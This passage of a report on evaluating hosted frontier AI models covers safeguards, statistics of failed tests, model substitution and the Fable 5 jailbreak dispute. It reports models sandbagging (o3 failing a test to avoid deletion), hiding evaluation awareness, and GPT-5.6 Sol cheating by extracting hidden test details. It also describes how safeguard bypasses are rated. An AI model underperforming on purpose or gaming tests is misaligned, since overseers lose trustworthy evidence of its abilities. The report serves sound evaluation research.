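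An invisible safeguard is much worse for a tester than a refusal, because the range in the earlier example depends on R, the number of tasks affected, and here R is unknown. The low average doesn't help the tester estimate R, because a government laboratory testing a model's ability to do AI research would send it mostly AI research tasks. Governments treat AI research as a potentially dangerous subject, and a poor result in it from Fable 5's first days on sale is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic also reported that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which a tester reading a transcript would naturally blame on the model.

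### Summaries in place of reasoning

Models like Fable 5 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Testers would like to read it because it can show whether a failed attempt was nearly right, whether the model misunderstood the task, and whether it held back on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, neither model ever returns the original reasoning. Customers see none of it by default but can ask for a readable summary. The same restriction applies to approved users of Mythos 5, who have the cyber safeguards lifted.

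A tester may mistake the summary of a model's reasoning for a full record. The summary can leave out the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The full reasoning would be better evidence, but not conclusive. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal signals and found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without putting this into words.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, because a competitor's model can learn how to reach an answer more easily from worked reasoning than from answers alone. The classifier blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning, which would otherwise be an obvious way around the restriction. This is a reasonable way for a company to protect an expensive product, but the company has less reason to withhold the reasoning from a government laboratory that has agreed to keep it secret.

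### The same name at a later date

A test result describes the service on the day of the test, and the service can change while its name stays the same. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in June, Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, reran its programming test on it. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involved finding faults from the records of running software, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks that involved connecting pieces of software. The score on a separate test of office-style work hardly changed.

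Mercor attributed the loss to added safeguards. The uneven pattern fits that explanation, since a generally weaker model would probably have scored lower everywhere, but scores alone can't prove that the weights were the same. The result also comes from one company's own test. Whatever the cause, a government that had tested Fable 5 in early June and quoted the result in August would have been describing a version of the service that was no longer available.

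Safeguards also change between versions. When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, it kept the safeguards aimed at the same risky exchanges but allowed some searching for software flaws. A higher cyber score for Fable 5.1 could therefore come from a better model, a looser filter or both. The software around a model can also change. Goldman reported that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that lowered its performance.

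In these cases the company at least says which model it is serving, but a less honest provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways to do this. The provider might use quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. It might send only a random share of requests to the cheaper model. Or it might recognise questions from a well-known test and use the genuine model only for those. The researchers set up these scenarios to test detection methods, from asking the model its name to statistically comparing its answers with the genuine model's.

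Random substitution is hard to detect from test scores. Suppose the advertised model gets 80% of a set of questions right and a cheaper one gets 60%. If the provider uses the cheaper model for a tenth of requests, the score falls only to 78%. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 points either way, so the tester couldn't distinguish this fall from chance. The tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a good chance of noticing it, even if they knew the genuine model's exact score.

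*API-TAIL* (2026) uses the returned text, which contains far more information than a right-or-wrong score. The auditor sends prompts to the service, then runs a private copy of the advertised model over each answer to calculate how likely that model would have been to produce each token. A different model will tend to produce some tokens that would be very unlikely from the advertised one. The method doesn't require the service to report probabilities or apply the auditor's settings.

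Substitution is hard to detect because honest providers also do things that change a model's answers. They choose how much randomness to allow, add hidden instructions and run the model on different software, usually without publishing the details. *API-TAIL* therefore warns against comparing a service with a single reference copy, because the auditor could mistake an ordinary setting for fraud.

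A more basic problem for a government testing Fable 5 is that it has no private copy to compare with. The example in *API-TAIL* is Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights the auditor can run. With a closed model, the developer would have to do the calculation itself or let the government do it on the developer's machines. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify a model from its reasoning summaries alone, with only an ordinary customer's access. It notes that methods based only on answers or style are often unreliable when the substitution is realistic. Its own method needs reasoning summaries, which Fable 5 supplies only on request.

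A government with only a customer account can check whether the service changed during the main test by keeping a private set of harmless questions, asking each one many times before and after the test, and comparing the two sets of answers. A clear difference would show that the service had changed, though not whether the cause was the weights, the safeguards or a setting. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had stayed the same, because a change to the cyber filters alone would not affect the answers to harmless questions.

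## What a failed test shows when use is limited

Suppose a government laboratory's log shows that the intended model answered every request and that no safeguard intervened, yet the model never completed the task. This result doesn't establish that the model can't do the task. The laboratory may have made too few attempts or given the model too little time, money or equipment, or the model may have held back.

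### Why ten failures prove so little

Customers can rarely make as many attempts as a statistician would want. The AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attacks. An account limited to 20 million tokens a day could make one full-length attempt every five days, so ten would take about seven weeks. A spending cap also limits the number of attempts. Terms of use may prohibit some tasks unless the developer agrees to an exception.

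Account bans can also bias the sample, because the attempts that come closest to a working attack may be the most likely to get an account suspended. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can't reliably evaluate a model through its commercial service alone, partly because rate limits may prevent statistically significant results.

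The cost of a small sample is easy to calculate. Let p be the model's chance of success on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance of one failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)^n

A tester who has seen n failures can ask how high p could be before such a run of bad luck became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

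highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. If its true success rate were higher than that, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. When the number of attempts, n, is large and all of them fail, the bound is close to 3 divided by n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
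|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous. An attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If ten thousand people each try once, about a hundred will succeed.

Those 300 attempts may cost an attacker only about $3,000. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the average attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, and the most expensive cost under $60. The attacker may care about only one target, but a laboratory has to test many tasks. At the same average, 300 attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag collection would cost over $200,000.

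Attackers can't always retry freely, though. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can fail 299 times without anybody noticing, but an early failure against a well-defended network may set off an alarm and end the attack.

The formula also applies only to attempts made under the same conditions. A laboratory that uses a poor prompt 300 times learns that the model seldom succeeds with that prompt, but may learn very little about how often it would succeed with a better one.

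### A simulated attack, run ten times

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, even when some succeed. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished a 32-step corporate network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, as would three or fewer if it were at the top.

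If the true success rate was 30%, a customer limited to three attempts would have had a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no successes. That customer could then have truthfully reported that Mythos Preview failed every time, as all earlier models had.

The developer later gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. The improvement could be due to chance. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing the attack, their results over ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

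Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on industrial equipment, gives better evidence of improvement. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had warned that the April failure didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The later success doesn't prove that the April version could have finished. But an official who wrote in April that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have needed to correct the statement by May.

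Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's original count for GPT-5.5 on the corporate network, 2 successes in 10 attempts. AISI later gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. The first version of Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10, and neither count for GPT-5.5 can establish which model was better.

### Budgets that end an attempt too soon

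More attempts don't help if every attempt stops too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the 32-step attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A laboratory could have made 300 attempts with 10 million tokens each, seen them all fail, and correctly calculated an upper bound of 1% on the success rate at that budget. It would probably have missed an ability that AISI saw in three of its ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, despite using three times as many tokens in total.

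The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks to keep results comparable over time, although it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved, on every attempt, five of the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit.

Across its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. About 8% of the institute's tasks became solvable only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares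 seven models on the two simulated networks, found no budget at which progress levelled off.

Larger budgets may improve performance on hacking more than on most other tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Larger budgets helped considerably in mathematics and command-line work, but on a collection of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

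Knowing whether an answer was right helped most where it could guide a further search. An attacker often gets this information from the target, because an exploit either gives access or produces an error message, whereas someone following a model's laboratory instructions may wait weeks to learn that a step was wrong. A failed hacking test with a small budget is therefore particularly weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

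A tester can plot the success rate against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the attempts end, the final score is a lower bound. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on the number of turns, or a harness that handles long conversations badly, can also flatten it. They recommend looking at both ends of the curve. Performance with a small token budget helps estimate what attackers with few resources could do, and performance with a large one helps estimate what attackers who can spend freely could do.

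### Two problems solved, or five

A mathematics experiment from September 2026 shows how much a spending limit can hide about a model's abilities, even when the subject is harmless. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 unsolved conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

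Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures. They put the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The cheapest solution to any of the three additional conjectures cost $363, so a tester who kept to the $300 limit would have recorded all three as failures. For two of them, only one of three attempts succeeded.

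Even the original score depended on the exact spending limit. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the testing software used those of an older, cheaper model. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but doing so cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score once they knew the real prices. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because the software had overstated Astra's remaining budget and Astra paced its work accordingly.

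Astra's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. Of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, 56 received between two and five complete attempts, 172 in total. Together, these failures suggest an average success rate below 2% per attempt. But after three failures on a particular conjecture, a success rate as high as 63% on that conjecture is still plausible. Some failures may also be due more to the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean than to the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

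Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The failure of five leading models on a fixed budget was therefore a poor guide to how long the problems would remain unsolved, though this doesn't show that the version of Astra in the test could have solved the 17 with more money.

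Spending more on repeated attempts doesn't always reveal much more about what a model can do. In older work on a different collection of mathematics problems, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and found only one solution that no other run had produced. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model solved. A tester who has already made many attempts may therefore learn more by adding a tool than by making another ten attempts with the same setup.

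Time limits can be as restrictive as spending limits. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days. One of Astra's successful attempts took 84 hours, so a laboratory with five days could complete only one attempt of that length unless its rate limit allowed several at once. It would also have little time to fix a fault in its harness and start again.

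### When a model holds back

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. This is a problem for a capability test if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. The note gave the model an obvious reason to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary tests.

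In that case the model's full reasoning revealed it, but a model's reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Recognising a test doesn't mean the model lowered its score, but testers can't rule that out by searching for an admission.

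*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could detect hidden ability without a confession. A team of three or four people investigated five models. Another team had trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a particular trigger. The other three were harmless, though two had odd behaviors, such as switching languages mid-answer. The testers didn't know which models were which, but they had far more access than any customer. They had the weights, could read the models' internal signals, and could compare them with a weaker model they trusted.

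The testers first had 160 person-hours in which they could do anything except train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit for release, but Cedar was hiding its ability on several kinds of test. In an easier practice round, methods that relied only on the models' answers had mostly worked, though they missed one underperforming model.

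The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. When they trained Cedar on one correct worked example, its performance rose sharply, and they recognised that it had been holding back. They also cleared one of the harmless models but became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, so their final score was only two out of five. They ran out of time before they could train that model on the hacking tasks where it was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed it.

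In later tests, training on one correct example of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That uncertainty matters more to someone investigating the model's motives than to a government that wants to know what the model can do. But a customer usually can't train a hosted model this way.

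The experiment involved only five models and one team of testers in its main round, so two out of five is a poor estimate of how often testers would succeed elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the other team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it and the testers had no such reasoning to catch. Models that sandbag without being trained to might be easier to detect, or might resist training better. Taylor and colleagues think today's models are unlikely to escape even basic monitoring. A government therefore has no good reason to assume that every failure is deliberate, but a customer who sees only answers is unlikely to detect a deliberate failure.

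### Three scores from one well-equipped test

Good access reduces these problems but may not produce a clear answer. In June 2026, the research non-profit METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own harness. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

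The model repeatedly cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it used an intermediate submission to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness.

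| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure. But a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly, so a failure recorded this way doesn't show that the model couldn't do the task. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it avoided. Discarding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The choice would be even harder in a hacking test, where breaking into the scoring system demonstrates the ability being tested.

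METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models, relying on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, but METR said that it hadn't changed any conclusions because of the review. A customer without the raw reasoning might not have noticed some of the cheating, and could have reported a time horizon more than twenty times as long as METR's standard estimate.

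### How to word a negative result

An official who has to report a negative result could use a form like this, with invented figures:

Between 2 and 6 November, the laboratory made ten attempts at a simulated network attack through an ordinary customer account, with a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt. All ten failed, although no safeguard intervened. A success rate above 26% is therefore unlikely with this setup, but the result does not show that the model is unable to carry out the attack. The model was still making progress when the attempts ended, so a larger token budget might produce a success. The laboratory also cannot rule out deliberate underperformance, because it could not read the model's full reasoning or train the model.

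If the model failed ten times on a ministry's own code, with the ministry's usual budget, that would be enough for the ministry to decide whether to buy the service. But a regulator deciding whether the model is safe enough to release without strong safeguards can't rely on those failures, because attackers may spend more on each attempt and try many more times.

The regulator could put more weight on a failure if the model had made hundreds of attempts with good tools, and its success rate had stopped rising well before the budget ran out. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model had stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grew. The laboratory should also run the same harness on a task it knows the model can do. If the model fails that task too, the harness or the account settings may be at fault, and the laboratory should fix them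 before it reports anything about the harder task.

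## What a successful bypass of the safeguards shows

A successful bypass is stronger evidence than a failed attempt. If a customer gets a hosted model to write a working exploit despite its safeguards, the service can evidently do that, no matter how many other testers fail. But people often go further and conclude from a dangerous answer that the model itself is dangerous. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market after a finding of this kind, and the two sides disagreed mainly about how much one bypass proves.

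### One success as a lower bound

In the earlier invented example, a determined attacker could get a hosted model to solve 25 of 100 attack tasks. Officials rarely start with such a figure and are more likely to have a report that somebody used a bypass to complete one task. The report proves that reachable capability is at least 1 task in 100, but the true figure could be 1, 25 or 60.

A single success also says little about how often the bypass works. A reader of the report can turn round the earlier calculation for repeated failures and ask how low p, the chance of success on one attempt, could be before even one success in n attempts became implausible. With the usual threshold of 5%,

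lowest plausible p = 1 − 0.95^(1/n)

If a bypass worked on the only attempt made, its success rate is probably at least 5%. If it worked once in 100 attempts, the rate could be as low as 0.05%. Officials can't distinguish these cases from a report that shows only the successful transcript. Someone also has to check the model's answer, because a program that looks like an exploit may not run.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a bypass universal if it unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, and narrow if it unlocks only one behaviour. Most real attacks take several steps, so an attacker with a narrow bypass may get help with one step and be refused at the next.

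Some bypasses unlock nothing harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, and calls these requests the safety margin. A user can get past the classifiers within this margin and still not obtain anything harmful. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A cautious service may therefore receive more reports of bypasses than a lax one, because it blocks more harmless requests.

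Even a broad and reliable bypass adds almost nothing to what attackers can do if they can get the same help from a model they can download.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same weights, but gave Fable 5 much stronger safeguards, including fallback to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch without finding a universal bypass. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

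Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's later account, the model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays reports that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model and that officials suspected a group linked to China of having already used the same method. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

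On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him of a coming order. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

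The shutdown of the models for Americans seems to have been intended. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the order would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Two weeks of technical meetings followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and the bypass had involved those on Fable 5. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models. The approved list limited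 who could use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was on general sale and depended on its safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models* describes the conditions in his letter. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

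### The government's apparent argument

The letter of 12 June did not explain what was technically wrong with Fable 5. It did mention a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to the Reuters story in Dawn. That passage and officials' remarks to reporters suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch.
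2. Their bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities.
3. If American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too.
4. Adversaries with those abilities could harm the United States.
5. Anthropic would not withdraw the model voluntarily, so the government had to order it.

Both sides accepted that the researchers had obtained something that Fable 5's safeguards normally blocked. It was reasonable to assume that a foreign intelligence service could do the same, since a bypass requires only an account and some patience. Anthropic blocks access from inside China, but a state could probably get around this restriction.

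The most important claim is that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained this even after Anthropic told them that other available models could easily produce the same results. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the officials felt they had "proof" in Amazon's findings. The findings could support the claim if the model's output was dangerous in itself, or if the ease of getting it showed that somebody would soon get something worse.

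The ease of the bypass is a reason for some concern, because a service that fails in its first week may well fail again. But that concern has to be weighed against the thousands of hours that testers had already spent without finding a universal bypass. The same concern also applies to every other developer whose safeguards are no stronger.

The two sides gave different accounts of whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, and complained that it had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had been given 90 minutes and had not been told of any national security threat. Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

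### Anthropic's reply, and who checked it

Anthropic replied the same evening that the technique had revealed a small number of minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company had received only verbal evidence from the government, though it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a model, because every safeguard in use has such bypasses.

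This first reply did not mention the exploit code that Anthropic described on 30 June. Turning a flaw into an attack is usually more dangerous than finding the flaw. Anthropic later published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. The company classed finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk, so at least one of the outputs seems to have been of a kind it wanted to stop.

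Anthropic's best evidence came from repeating the work on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an adversary essentially nothing new.

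Anthropic did not report how many attempts each model needed in the replication or how much help it had. More importantly, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to obtain. Weaker models can match a strong one on an easy task, so their success doesn't show what the strong one would have done on a harder task with the same bypass. Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the replication alone can't establish that.

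Anthropic privately shared Amazon's report with an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work, that this was not a bypass, and that the order was hasty and misguided. Her reading supports Anthropic's description of the report, but she doesn't say that she repeated the tests.

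More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals can already do with other models, but much weaker evidence of what Amazon found.

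The letter didn't entirely help Anthropic either. Its signatories said that models of the Mythos class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. They also mocked Fable 5's safeguards for blocking basic defensive work. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) recalls that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, had long accused the company of spreading fear about AI to win favourable regulation. Anthropic was in an awkward position because it had warned for two months about what these models could do and then had to argue that a bypass of one was trivial. The two claims are compatible if the bypass never gave access to the abilities Anthropic had warned about.

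The government says it did its own checking. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, and said other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests once the problem seemed to need attention. Neither official said which tasks the testers used or how the model did on them, so outsiders cannot compare the results with Anthropic's.

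Some members of Congress objected to the process more than the conclusion. Senator Mark Warner, for example, accepted that restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified but said they needed clear rules and consistent standards.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

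A 99% block rate would not be reassuring by itself, because someone who keeps trying can succeed even with a 1% chance per attempt. However, repeating the same wording may not give a fresh chance each time, and a hundred blocked requests may alert the staff who monitor accounts. More importantly, the figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a technique that nobody has reported.

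According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough and asked for more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have one gap that needs closing. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why a single gap in them justified withdrawing the model from everyone.

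The research organisation FAR.AI independently tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what it would cost an attacker to reliably bypass each one's safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Knowing the cost of a reliable bypass is far more useful than knowing only that one exists. However, the test came after the new classifier, so its results apply to the repaired service and can't show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were on 12 June.

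Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine programming, but gave no figure for the increase. Even a small increase matters because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 programming requests a day and ten of them use the reported technique. The new classifier stops all or nearly all of the ten. If it also raises the false alarm rate by one percentage point, it blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests a day, or roughly 100 for every attack.

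Users soon complained that the model censored basic biology questions and had become more restricted in programming, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in The Batch. These complaints fit the drop that Mercor measured in Fable 5's ability to find faults in running software. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that blocking defensive requests left the organisations most in need of AI's help more exposed, since most of them would never qualify for Mythos 5. She pointed out that attackers could carry on with other models.

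### A scale for the severity of bypasses

Security specialists have long scored software flaws on a common scale, so that a company knows which to fix first. No such scale existed for bypasses in June 2026. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. It rates a bypass on four dimensions:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
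- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the scores understate the danger, for instance because the developer cannot fix the problem quickly. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

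In a hypothetical case, a researcher discovers a technique that makes a hosted model write a working attack on one flaw in a hospital's booking software. No public model or tool can write such an attack. An assessor might score this finding as follows.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | The attack would save even an expert a lot of work |
| Breadth | 0 | The technique works on a single flaw |
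| Ease of weaponization | 2 | It usually works within a few tries |
| Discoverability | 0 | It took months to find, and the researcher has told only the developer |

The total is 5, which sets a minimum level that the assessor could raise because hospitals depend on the software. If somebody later posts the technique on a public forum, discoverability rises to its maximum, which raises the total. If a new open-weight model can write the same attack without a bypass, the capability gain falls to zero and the finding drops to CJS-0, even though the technique still works just as well.

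Anthropic makes the same point in its draft with the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have been severe, but the same bypass scores zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

The zero-gain rule would have decided the Fable 5 case. Amazon's finding was CJS-0 if Anthropic's replication was sound, but it could have scored highly if officials were right that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. The scale turns a dispute about whether a bypass is "serious" into a question that a laboratory can test, though it doesn't establish who is right.

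The draft also leaves developers some room to be lenient with themselves. The comparison with existing tools determines whether a finding counts at all, and the draft lets the developer make it alone. A company that gives rival models more attempts or better prompts will get more out of them, which will make the bypass of its own model look less serious.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, proposed its own rating system, which grades a bypass by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The industry had not yet settled on a standard, and this was its second proposal.

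### What could have settled the dispute on 12 June

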